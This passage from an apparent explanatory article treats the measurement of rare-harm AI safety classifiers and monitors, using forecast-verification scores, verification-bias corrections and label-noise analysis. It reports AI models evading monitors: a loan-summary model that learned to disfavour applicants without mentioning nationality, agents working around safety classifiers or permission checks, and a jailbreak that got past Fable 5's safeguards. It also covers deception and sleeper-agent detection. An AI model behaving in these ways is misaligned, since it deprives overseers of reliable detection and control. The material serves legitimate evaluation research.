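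Scores also fall when evaluators define the event more strictly, for example by moving from heavy to extreme rain. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, studied 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. As they raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, they also raised the forecast threshold to keep the number of forecast events equal to the number that occurred.

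If events occur on a share p of occasions and a forecaster randomly forecasts events on the same share, chance produces hits on p² of all occasions. The true-positive rate is then p, which falls to zero as events become rarer. Skilled forecasters do better, but their true-positive rate H usually falls too. Since misses and false alarms are equal in number, the threat score is H / (2 − H). As H goes to zero, so do the threat score and Peirce's measure, while accuracy rises to 1. Stephenson and colleagues warned that these limits create the false impression that nobody can forecast rare events skilfully.

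The odds ratio (hits times correct negatives, divided by misses times false alarms) moved in the opposite direction. For the UK Met Office's forecasts, it kept rising as events became rarer, which would suggest that extreme rain was easier to forecast.

The mathematics does not require H to fall. Stephenson and colleagues noted that it could in principle level off above zero, but that no one had documented this for a weather forecasting system. Safety classifiers may behave differently, because a detailed request for a nerve agent may be easier to recognize than a vague question about pesticides.

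### Extremal dependence measures

Instead of measuring H itself, Stephenson and colleagues proposed measuring how fast it falls. They assumed that for rare events H is roughly proportional to a power of the base rate, and designed a score that settles at a value determined by that power. Other meteorologists then modified it. With q for the flag rate and F for the false-positive rate, the four measures are:

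- Extreme dependency score: EDS = (ln p − ln H) / (ln p + ln H)
- Symmetric extreme dependency score: SEDS = (ln q − ln H) / (ln p + ln H)
- Extremal dependence index: EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)
- Symmetric extremal dependence index: SEDI = (ln u − ln v) / (ln u + ln v), where u = F(1 − H) and v = H(1 − F)

At Eskdalemuir, the EDS quickly settled near 0.65 for the Met Office's model and 0.35 for persistence forecasts, which predict that the next six hours will be like the last six. Random forecasts have an EDS of zero. At these values, H falls by about 38% for the model, 67% for persistence and 90% for random forecasts when events become ten times rarer. These differences were hard to see in the conventional skill scores.

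The EDS has a serious flaw, which its inventors acknowledged in part: it ignores false alarms. A classifier that flags everything has an H of 1, so ln H is zero and the EDS is a perfect 1. Hogan, O'Connor and Illingworth (2009), in *Verification of cloud-fraction forecasts*, proposed the SEDS, which gives this classifier a score of zero. But the EDS and SEDS both depend on the base rate, so Ferro and Stephenson replaced p with F to obtain the EDI. Their SEDI also includes 1 − F and 1 − H, so it stays the same if "harmful" and "benign" swap places. For the three-score classifier with a threshold of 0.9, the results are:

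| Measure | Base rate 1% | Base rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat score | 0.43 | 0.014 |
| Peirce's measure | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| EDS | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| SEDS | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| EDI | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| SEDI | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The EDS improves even though precision falls from 60% to 1.5%. The EDI and SEDI stay the same, so they don't reflect the fall either.

The machine-learning software collection tidymodels now includes the SEDI as a measure for classifiers, and it is described there as reliable when one class is extremely rare. It is reliable only in the sense that the score doesn't drift towards a trivial value. Ferro and Stephenson's formula gives the three-score classifier's EDI of 0.83 a 95% margin of error of about 0.18 if the test includes ten harmful cases, and 0.06 if it includes 100.

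The newer indices also have faults. A classifier that catches every harmful case gets a perfect EDI even if it flags half of the benign ones. The SEDI is undefined if any cell of the two-by-two table is empty, which often happens in small tests. For example, if a test has 20 harmful cases, a classifier that catches 90% of such cases has a 12% chance of catching them all, which would leave the cell for misses empty.

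Ferro and Stephenson also recommend computing these measures only after adjusting the threshold so that the number of flags equals the number of events, because otherwise the values they approach as events become rarer may have no clear meaning. But a company that screens for weapons requests deliberately flags far more exchanges than are harmful, so the adjusted measures would describe a threshold the company doesn't use.

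### The case for Peirce's measure

Ebert and Milne, two philosophers, argue that the right measure has existed since 1884. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, set three requirements for a measure of skill in forecasting events such as avalanches:

- It should correct for success by chance.
- It should judge the forecasts against what happened, not what happened against the forecasts. This rules out measures that include precision, such as F1.
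- It should penalize a miss more than a false alarm.

They find that among the skill scores they survey, only Peirce's measure, H − F, meets all three. In one of their examples, two forecasters each have 5 hits and 500 correct negatives. The first has 1 miss and 5 false alarms, and the second has 5 misses and 1 false alarm. Peirce's measure gives the first 0.82 and the second 0.50, whereas the Heidke skill score, a popular alternative, gives both 0.62.

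Their survey doesn't include the extremal dependence measures. The EDI and SEDI depend only on H and F, score random forecasts at zero and also rank the first forecaster higher in this example, so the three requirements aren't a clear reason to choose Peirce's measure over them.

Peirce's measure also gives misses a weight that is hard to defend for very rare harms. Each miss lowers the score by 1 divided by the number of harmful cases, and each false alarm lowers it by 1 divided by the number of benign cases. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a miss therefore counts about 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, regardless of how serious the harm is. If a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% avoids about 9,000 false alarms but raises the score by only 0.009. Catching one more harmful exchange raises it by 0.01. For this reason, the reference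 site *Forecast verification* suggests that the measure may be more useful for more frequent events.

### Fitting a smooth curve

Another way to handle scarce data is to assume the joint distribution has a simple shape. Murphy and Wilks (1998), in *A case study of the use of statistical models in forecast verification*, did this for rain probabilities. They fitted a straight line to p(x|f), so that the frequency of rain rose steadily with the forecast probability. They described p(f) with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The line and the curve have two parameters each, so four numbers replaced 21. The fitted curves also smoothed out chance variation, because every forecast helped determine the whole line, not just the frequency in its own bin.

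The results are only as accurate as the assumed shapes. A beta curve would hide the fact that The Weather Channel gave a 60% chance of rain thousands of times but hardly ever 50%. It would also blur the cluster of harmless steps at the maximum suspicion score that made GPT-6.1 Sol look worthless at a strict limit.

A straight line is reasonable for rain forecasts that are already close to calibrated, but it can fail badly for rare harms. The following table fits two curves to the original 10,000 exchanges of the three-score classifier. The logistic curve assumes that the log-odds of harm rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the score:

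| Score | Observed frequency of harm | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 53% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 17% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.10% | −0.05% | 0.15% |

The straight line gives a negative probability in the row that contains the misses. The logistic curve stays between 0 and 1, but it implies 14 harmful exchanges in the bottom row when there were 10. With real data, an evaluator who had labelled few low-scoring exchanges couldn't check this figure and would have to rely on the assumed shape.

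Meteorologists also fit smooth curves to p(f|x). The binormal model describes the whole ROC curve with two parameters by assuming that, on some scale, the scores of events and non-events both follow normal distributions. *Forecast verification*, a review, gives a rule of thumb that the model needs more than ten events. Many safety tests can meet that requirement, but ten events can't show whether the assumption holds at false-positive rates below 0.1%.

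Extreme-value models estimate performance on events rarer than any in the data. In *A Probability Model for Verifying Deterministic Forecasts of Extreme Events*, Ferro described forecast quality with two parameters and used them to compare two computer models' forecasts of daily rain. One parameter determines how fast the true-positive rate falls as events become rarer, and the other sets its level. The EDS measures only the first, so two systems with the same EDS can have different true-positive rates.

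This kind of extrapolation assumes that extreme events are larger versions of moderate ones. That is plausible for rain, but according to the review, tornadoes have no milder form, and heat waves and fog can differ in kind from ordinary weather. For safety classifiers, the assumption may hold for requests that range from slightly to very dangerous. It is much less plausible for sabotage, because an agent deliberately hiding its actions differs in kind from one making an ordinary coding mistake.

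The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses the symmetric extremal dependence index (SEDI) to score forecasts of events that occur once or twice a year, and it examines the most extreme events individually (Haiden, 2014, *Verification of extreme events in numerical weather prediction*). A developer could likewise estimate error rates for common policy violations and investigate each confirmed case of sabotage separately, including the score the classifier gave at every step.

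## What if the true outcome is unknown?

Filling in the tables so far requires knowing whether each exchange was harmful, which is often unknown for safety classifiers. Two people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model lied. A company may also check only the exchanges its classifier flagged, and then nobody knows how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

The AUROC and the error rates at a fixed threshold also require outcomes, so they have the same problems as the joint distribution. Only the flag rate and the distribution of scores, p(f), can be computed without outcomes.

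### Lies, reflexes and role-play

To test a deception detector, researchers need clearly deceptive and clearly honest cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field does not yet have them. They want to detect strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. The label therefore depends on what the model believed and wanted, but a transcript contains only what it wrote.

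Some deceptive behaviour is closer to a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is more like the opossum. To tell the two apart, researchers can change what the target of the deception believes and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that whines at the door to play in the garden may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it is more likely to be acting out of habit.

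The same doubt applies to the sleeper agents on which Anthropic's probe had an AUROC above 0.99. If those models wrote insecure code as a conditioned response to a date, the result is little evidence of how well the probe would detect a model that was trying to fool someone.

Role-play causes a different problem. In one case from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were. MASK counts this as a lie because it contradicts a fact in the instructions. But Gemini wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, in which the agent snaps to attention and hides the adrenaline in his veins, and an author who writes such a scene isn't trying to deceive the reader.

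Smith and colleagues looked for signs that the models could detect that MASK's scenarios were fictional. They asked several Google models whether its instructions were likely to occur in real use, and most rated them much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the instructions, it often named an AI safety researcher. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since asking about realism may itself make a model more likely to judge the instructions unrealistic.

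A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A request to stop role-playing almost always made Gemini drop its MASK characters, but it was very hard to talk out of claiming to be Qwen. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" did not make the claim as hard to dislodge. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its answers were honest, and a researcher who assumed that Gemini still knew its real identity would mislabel them as lies.

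Such labelling mistakes can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test contains 100 answers labelled as lies and 100 ordinary honest answers, but the model believed what it said in 40 of the supposed lies. A perfect detector flags the 60 real lies and gets a measured true-positive rate of 60%. A detector that merely reacts to strange instructions flags all 100 and gets 100%, with no false alarms on the ordinary answers. The second detector also has the higher AUROC, so switching to that measure would not reveal the error.

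### Four other sources of labels

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around these problems. They found all of them useful but none sufficient.

One option is to label an answer as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. For the models of 2025, this was usually clear evidence. But the method labels a deceptive answer as honest if the reasoning doesn't state the intention. A detector that only looks for talk of deception in the reasoning would do very well on such a test, and the results wouldn't show whether it could catch a model that didn't write down its plan. More capable models may be able to deceive without written reasoning, or hide their plans in coded language.

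Researchers can also train a model to hold a known false belief, for example by training it on invented documents that describe a world in which the belief is true. They still have to check that the model accepted the belief, using the same questions and comparisons as for any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, its answers no longer help with this check. Beliefs that affect other behaviour are more promising, because researchers can observe the effects without asking about the belief. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may adjust its advice accordingly. However, few beliefs have such observable effects, and training a model to lie more often may only teach it to give false answers by reflex.

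Agents offer better evidence than chatbots because their actions can contradict their words. But there are also more possible innocent explanations in real tasks. Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of the time did not deceive strategically in natural settings. They described a model that summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have planned this to get past the monitor or acquired a habit of harsh wording. The researchers thought the habit more likely, but said that only further investigation could show which was true.

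The last option is to train detectors on simple lies and hope that they also work on strategic ones. They might, but nobody can test this without confirmed examples. A company would want evidence that the detectors work on strategic lies before withdrawing a model because of a detector's score.

### Known falsehoods

A more modest aim is to detect statements that a model believes are false, whatever its motive. Smith and colleagues point out that a strategic deceiver must be able to make such statements, so a falsehood detector would help catch it. If the model misleads by leaving something out, an investigator could ask follow-up questions and run the detector on the answers. Examples of deliberate falsehoods are also easier to collect than examples of scheming, because models produce them more readily.

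The label still depends on what the model believes. An honest mistake doesn't count, so researchers have to know whether the model knew its answer was wrong. A model trained to give a wrong answer after a trigger phrase may know that the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It's also unclear whether a line spoken by a fictional character is a falsehood. The prompt about Qwen causes the same problem as before.

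Even so, detecting falsehoods is more workable, because researchers no longer have to establish what the model wanted, which they can't observe. They can't observe what it believed either, but they can partly test that by asking the same question in several neutral settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues' falsehood probes succeeded at detecting sabotage, which shows that the approach can be useful. The outcome in those tests was whether the agent had begun its harmful side task, which doesn't depend on a theory of its beliefs.

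A company can choose an outcome that it can check against its records, such as whether an agent deleted files without permission or whether the agent's report matched what it did. A monitor tested on the accuracy of reports isn't strictly a deception detector, because an honest but false report counts as positive, but its miss rate is well defined as the share of false reports it fails to flag.

Some cases will remain undecided even with a clear rule. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a person checked language-model judges' verdicts on whether agents had been overeager. For one kind of behaviour, the person answered "can't tell" twice because the transcript contained too little evidence, and the paper excluded these cases instead of counting them as negatives. For another kind, the person and the judge disagreed on three of ten cases,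 which put the judge's estimated precision at 0.55, but the paper concluded that the judge had applied the written rule correctly.

Excluding undecided cases is reasonable if there are few of them, but it can hide a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 flagged exchanges and finds 60 harmful, 25 benign and 15 impossible to classify. The precision is 71% without the undecided cases, 60% if they were all benign and 75% if they were all harmful. A developer can publish all three figures.

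### Checking only the flagged cases

Now suppose that reviewers can label every exchange correctly but read only the flagged ones. With the threshold at 0.9, the three-score classifier flags 100 of its original 10,000 exchanges, and the company knows this much:

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | ? | ? | 9,900 |

The precision is 60 / 100, or 60%. If the classifier missed m harmful exchanges, its true-positive rate is 60 / (60 + m). Since m could be anything from 0 to 9,900, the rate could be between 0.6% and 100%. The false-positive rate is less uncertain, because if harm is rare, nearly all of the 9,900 unflagged exchanges are benign and the rate is close to 0.4%.

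Reading a few unflagged exchanges helps only if the company analyses them carefully. Suppose the reviewers read 495 of them, chosen at random, and find two harmful ones. Among all the exchanges they checked, the classifier caught 60 of 62 harmful ones, or 97%, and flagged 40 of 533 benign ones, or 7.5%. But the true rates are 60% and 0.4%. The checked exchanges include every flagged one but only a twentieth of the others, so they contain too few misses and correct negatives.

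Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors often perform an expensive or invasive examination only on patients who test positive. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives the example of a test that detects 80% of cases of a disease. If doctors examine everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative, the test appears to detect 98%.

Precision remains correct because the decision to check depended only on the flag, so the checked exchanges in the flagged group are typical of the rest. That changes if reviewers also use other information to choose what to read. For example, a company that reads only the flagged exchanges that drew complaints would probably overestimate its classifier's precision. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same problem in medical tests.

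### The correction by Begg and Greenes

In 1983 Begg and Greenes published what became the standard correction. It estimates how often harm occurs in each group from the exchanges that reviewers checked, then applies those frequencies to the whole group. If q is the flag rate, then

true-positive rate = P(harmful | flagged) × q / [P(harmful | flagged) × q + P(harmful | not flagged) × (1 − q)]

For the classifier, the first product is 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 and the second is 2/495 × 0.99 = 0.004. The true-positive rate is therefore 0.006 / 0.010, or 60%. This method is sampling by score with only two groups, flagged and unflagged, where each checked exchange from the unflagged group counts as 20 exchanges.

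The correction can change a result greatly. Alonzo describes a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain who took a heart test. Doctors examined the arteries of 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. Among the patients they examined, the test had detected 74.1% of those with coronary artery disease. The correction lowered this estimate to 24.0%.

The corrected figure may be too low. Doctors examined 28 patients who had tested negative, and 15 of them had the disease. The doctors had probably chosen patients who worried them for other reasons, and such patients would not be typical of the 379 they did not examine. A method by Kosinski and Barnhart, which Alonzo also describes, avoids any assumption about the unexamined patients by trying every possible number of cases among them. For this study, it gives a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 83%.

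Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, treat unchecked outcomes as missing data. The simple corrections require that the chance of a check depend only on the test result and other recorded facts, so they fail if it also depends on the outcome itself. This is a risk for safety classifiers, because people are much more likely to discover an exchange the classifier missed if it leads to a real attack.

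A random sample removes this risk. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) recommends one for programs that search medical records for patients with a particular condition. Reviewers read every record the program flags and a random sample of the others. If the sample contains no misses, the method gives an upper limit on the number of misses among all the unflagged records. This limit is the largest number that would still leave at least a 2.5% chance of drawing none. If reviewers found no harmful exchanges in their sample of 495, the classifier could still have missed up to 71, and its true-positive rate could be as low as 46%.

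Even with a random sample, the result depends on very few cases:

| Harmful exchanges found among the 495 | Estimated misses | Estimated true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 75% |
| 2 | 40 | 60% |
| 3 | 60 | 50% |
| 4 | 80 | 43% |

The classifier missed 40 exchanges, and the sample has about a 13% chance of containing none of them. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows the same instability in medical studies. In its example of 500 patients, changing one patient's result raised the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%. A published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected rate of 100% because it had found no misses. One miss would have reduced it to 70%.

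The AUROC is no more stable. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people and a true AUROC of 0.750, in which doctors checked about 10% of them, mostly those with high scores. In repeated simulations, the middle 95% of corrected AUROCs ran from 0.577 to 0.860. A study of 100 people would be about as precise if doctors checked all of them.

Reviewers can find misses with less reading if the misses cluster at certain scores. Of the 40 exchanges that the three-score classifier missed, 30 are among the 300 that scored 0.3, so reviewers would find most of the misses by reading those 300. Tang and colleagues propose checking a small pilot sample first to see whether the misses cluster. In their simulations, directing the remaining checks to the riskier records improved the estimates when misses were concentrated there, but made little difference otherwise.

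### OpenAI's coding agents

The monitor that raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts on OpenAI's own coding agents raised none at the highest level, OpenAI reported in 2026. It also flagged every case of misbehaviour that employees had reported independently. These figures fill only the last column of the table:

| | Misbehaved | Did not misbehave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate alert | ? | ? | about 1,000 |
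| No such alert | ? | ? | tens of millions |

The 1,000 alerts include employees' tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring can flag legitimate activity, so not all of the alerts are hits. Reviewers could read them to split the top row into hits and false alarms and calculate the precision. There were no alerts at the highest level, so both flagged cells for severe misbehaviour are zero, either because no severe misbehaviour occurred or because the monitor did not recognize it.

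The employees' reports provide some evidence about misses, because they came from a source other than the monitor. However, employees tend to notice the same obvious cases that a monitor catches easily. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs, obviously in 40 and subtly in 60, and the monitor flags all the obvious cases and half the subtle ones. If employees report ten obvious cases, the monitor will have flagged all ten, even though it missed 30% of the misbehaviour.

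A random sample of the other runs would be better evidence, but it would need to be very large. Suppose there were 20 million runs and all 1,000 alerts were correct. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged runs and found no misbehaviour, up to about 6,000 cases could remain, and the monitor might have caught only 14% of the total. To show that it caught at least 90%, reviewers would have to read about 540,000 unflagged runs without finding any misbehaviour.

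Cases with known outcomes take less work to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a newer monitor for agents that work for long periods. The company recreated a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved and ran them with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is evidence about the misbehaviour column, but only for kinds of misbehaviour already discovered. OpenAI could add to it by publishing how many of its employees' deliberate tests the monitor missed.

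Anthropic has published a similar figure for its internal use of Mythos 5.1. Its monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks, or starting other agents without those safeguards, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This figure includes only the cases that were caught, so if the monitoring missed half of them, the true share would be twice as high.

### Rerouted sessions on Claude Fable 5

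When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they triggered, the system handed the request to a weaker model, which at the time was Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers.

This is a flag rate per session, so it gives the totals for flagged and unflagged sessions but none of the four cells inside the table. It isn't comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because even a long session counts as flagged after a single rerouted request.

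The flag rate limits the precision, because the number of hits can't exceed the number of harmful sessions. If the rate is 5% and one session in 1,000 is harmful, the classifiers flag 50 of every 1,000 sessions, and at most one of those can be a hit, so the precision is at most 2%. The flag rate doesn't limit misses in this way, because the classifiers could catch every harmful session or none and still flag 5%.

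Whether a flag counts as a false alarm also depends on how the outcome is defined. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. Blocking such a request is a hit if the outcome is "a request that the classifier is meant to block", but usually a false alarm if the outcome is "a request from someone who intends harm".

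The same difficulty affects the one detection rate Anthropic gave. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. That is a true-positive rate for one known method. But Anthropic also said the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, so these cases may not be positives under the stricter definition.

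The launch figure is also out of date. Anthropic said the new classifier flagged more benign requests during ordinary programming, and its August update then greatly reduced the number of rerouted biology requests. The company now keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, so it could check a random sample of sessions that were not rerouted. For some biology requests, though, a reviewer who could see the whole session still couldn't tell whether the user was developing a vaccine or a weapon.

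### Random label errors

Reviewers also make mistakes. Let r be the share of harmful exchanges that a reviewer correctly labels as harmful, and e the share of benign ones that the reviewer labels as harmful by mistake. If the true precision is P, then

measured precision = rP + e(1 − P)

The first term falls below P because the reviewer misses some hits, while the second adds false alarms that the reviewer mistook for hits. Measured precision is too low when most flags are correct, because the first error is larger, but it can be too high when most flags are wrong.

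Suppose that r is 90% and e is 1%, and that the reviewer reads every exchange, flagged or not. For the three-score classifier with a threshold of 0.9, the results are:

| Base rate | True precision | Measured precision | True-positive rate | Measured true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.3% | 89.4% | 60% | 59% |
| 1% | 60% | 54.4% | 60% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 2.3% | 60% | 0.9% |

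In the last row, a million exchanges produce 4,100 flags. The reviewer labels about 94 of these as harmful, but 40 of the 94 are benign. The measured precision is more than 1.5 times the true precision.

The true-positive rate is distorted far more, because nearly all the benign exchanges are unflagged. The reviewer mistakes almost 10,000 of them for misses, when the classifier missed only 40. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged exchanges would produce the same error, so the Begg and Greenes correction would make a decent classifier look useless.

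*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) shows how wrong labels from a language model can make a perfect medical classifier appear to miss cases. When 30% of patients are ill, the classifier's lowest measured detection rate is 79.4%, which matches the rate calculated by assuming the labels are right for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. With the same label accuracy and 10% of patients ill, the measured rate would be 50%.

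Estimates of the base rate have the same weakness. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a case where 0.1% of content violates a policy. If a language model finds 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of what it flags is acceptable, and the measured base rate is 90% too high.

If r and e are known, a method called the Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias. Applied to precision, it is

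true precision = (measured precision − e) / (r − e)

For the last row of the table, this gives (0.023 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 1.5%. But the answer is very sensitive to e. The company will calculate a precision of 2.0% if it believes e is 0.5%, and 0.9% if it believes e is 1.5%. Even testing the reviewer on 1,000 exchanges known to be benign would leave a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points in e.

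A second reviewer is often more practical. Suppose the second reviewer rereads everything the first labelled as harmful and independently makes errors at the same rates. Both reviewers then label about 49 of the 60 hits as harmful, but fewer than one of the 4,040 false alarms. The measured precision is 1.2%, which is slightly too low instead of much too high.

The errors may not be independent. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people sorting images of blood cells, explains that people miss more positives when positives are rare, and that reviewers who see the same low base rate tend to make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who have both read thousands of harmless exchanges may therefore miss the same hits. If the same ambiguous requests mislead them both, the second reading will leave more false alarms in the count than this calculation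 suggests.

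## What if users, models and attacks change?

Even with perfect labels, a joint distribution describes only one population during one period. Weather forecasters have this problem too, but their forecasts don't change the weather. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because people respond to a published forecast and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road, which then fills up as drivers switch to it.

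Chatbot users can learn which requests a classifier blocks, and a model can learn which behaviour a monitor flags. Smith and colleagues described a model that learned to criticize loan applicants of certain nationalities without mentioning nationality. In that sense, the model had adapted to its monitor, whether or not it planned to.

### Four kinds of change

Each kind of change moves a different part of p(f, x), where f is the score and x the outcome:

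- If only the base rate changes, p(x) moves and p(f|x) stays the same. A company can reweight the old data by outcome, as it would for a balanced test.
- If the mix of cases changes, p(f|x) moves, because different kinds of harmful or benign case receive different scores. Reweighting by kind of case works if the old data include every kind.
- If people or models adapt to the classifier, p(f|x) moves again, mostly for harmful cases. Reweighting fails because the old data don't contain the new behaviour.
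- If the classifier's interventions alter outcomes, p(x|f) moves at the scores that lead to action. Reweighting works only if the company sometimes took no action at those scores.

To adjust for a new mix of traffic, the company weights each old case by the new share of its kind divided by the old share. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) derives this weight by assuming that the chance of each outcome stays the same for any given input. Suppose that 1,000 of the three-score classifier's 9,900 benign exchanges were medical questions, and that 30 of these scored 0.9, compared with 10 of the other 8,900. If medical questions grow to half of benign traffic, each old medical question gets a weight of about five, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.4% to 1.6%. If the new traffic also includes legal questions and the old data had none, reweighting cannot account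 for them.

Attacks drift this way even when nobody is targeting the classifier. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign requests, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own verdicts, without new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognize most of each week's new ones. They warn that this retraining method fails on completely new attacks, and they assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

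A new version of the monitored model can also change p(f|x), even if users send the same requests. A probe reads the model's activations, which change when the developer retrains the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated such changes by disturbing the activations that a toxicity classifier read. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so a company that monitored confidence might not have noticed the failure.

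The disturbance was artificial and may have been larger than the shift of about one degree that the paper describes. By the paper's formula for random noise, the noise would be more than half as long as the original vector, so real updates may do less damage. The paper's advice to retest with labelled data at every model update is still sensible, because the old test can't show how much damage an update did.

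### When the classifier changes the outcome

Interventions distort an evaluation only if the outcome happens after the score. Blocking a request doesn't change whether the user asked for a weapon, but stopping an agent's action can change whether it causes damage.

Suppose the three-score classifier scores 10,000 agent actions and the outcome is damage. Of the 100 actions that score 0.9, 60 would cause damage, but reviewers stop all 100. The records then show no damage at that score, so the classifier's precision there appears to be zero. If a developer retrained the classifier on these records, it would learn to give the most dangerous actions low scores.

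*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem in hospitals. An algorithm predicts which patients will need to return within 30 days, and doctors arrange follow-up visits for those at high risk. If the visits help, fewer of these patients return, so the algorithm's observed precision is too low. The paper treats verification bias as an early form of the same problem, although in verification bias the score affects only who gets checked.

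The bias also makes calibration ambiguous. Suppose that an action would cause damage 60% of the time without supervision, and that reviewers supervise in proportion to the score s, which lowers the risk to 0.6 × (1 − s). A score of 0.6 matches the unsupervised risk, but damage then occurs only 24% of the time. Only a score of 0.375 matches the risk that results from it, since 0.6 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.375. Economists proved in the 1950s that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. However, reviewers need the unsupervised risk of 0.6 to decide which actions to supervise.

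Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that when predictions influence outcomes, a predictor can be perfectly calibrated on the data it produces and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, suppose that reviewers see the score before they label a case and defer to it, labeling half of the cases scored 0.5 as harmful. A classifier that gives every case 0.5 will then look perfectly calibrated, even though its scores don't distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. Hiding the scores from reviewers prevents this particular error.

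Randomization is the most direct way to measure what would have happened without an intervention. Feng and colleagues compare monitoring based on doctors' ordinary choices with monitoring based on random assignment to follow-up. A company could let a random share of an AI agent's flagged actions go ahead, but only where the possible damage is small.

When randomization would be dangerous, a company can compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. The two groups are almost alike, but the classifier acts mainly on the first. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to 412 million Facebook comments. After Facebook deleted a comment, its author broke the rules less often, and so did other people in threads with 20 or fewer comments. Hiding comments had no statistically significant effect.

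Deletion therefore seems to lower the later base rate, a benefit that doesn't appear in the classifier's precision or recall. But the researchers measured rule-breaking by how many later comments Facebook hid or deleted, so any users who had learned to evade detection would also have counted as better behaved. The method estimates the effect only for comments near the threshold, not for the most blatant ones.

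### Failures unlike the training data

A developer can't reweight old data to predict how a monitor will handle a failure that nobody has seen. Testing this is also difficult, because commercial classifiers have trained on so many known failures that researchers can't easily find one outside the training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own monitors on data that excluded certain failures. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

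The guard models' training set has 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. Seven test sets each contain a kind of failure missing from the training set. Four have unfamiliar prompts: jailbreaks, insecure code, and two kinds of deception about software tools. The other three have familiar prompts but unfamiliar answers, which show scheming, extreme flattery, or attempts to control the user. The researchers set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of safe conversations like those in the training set.

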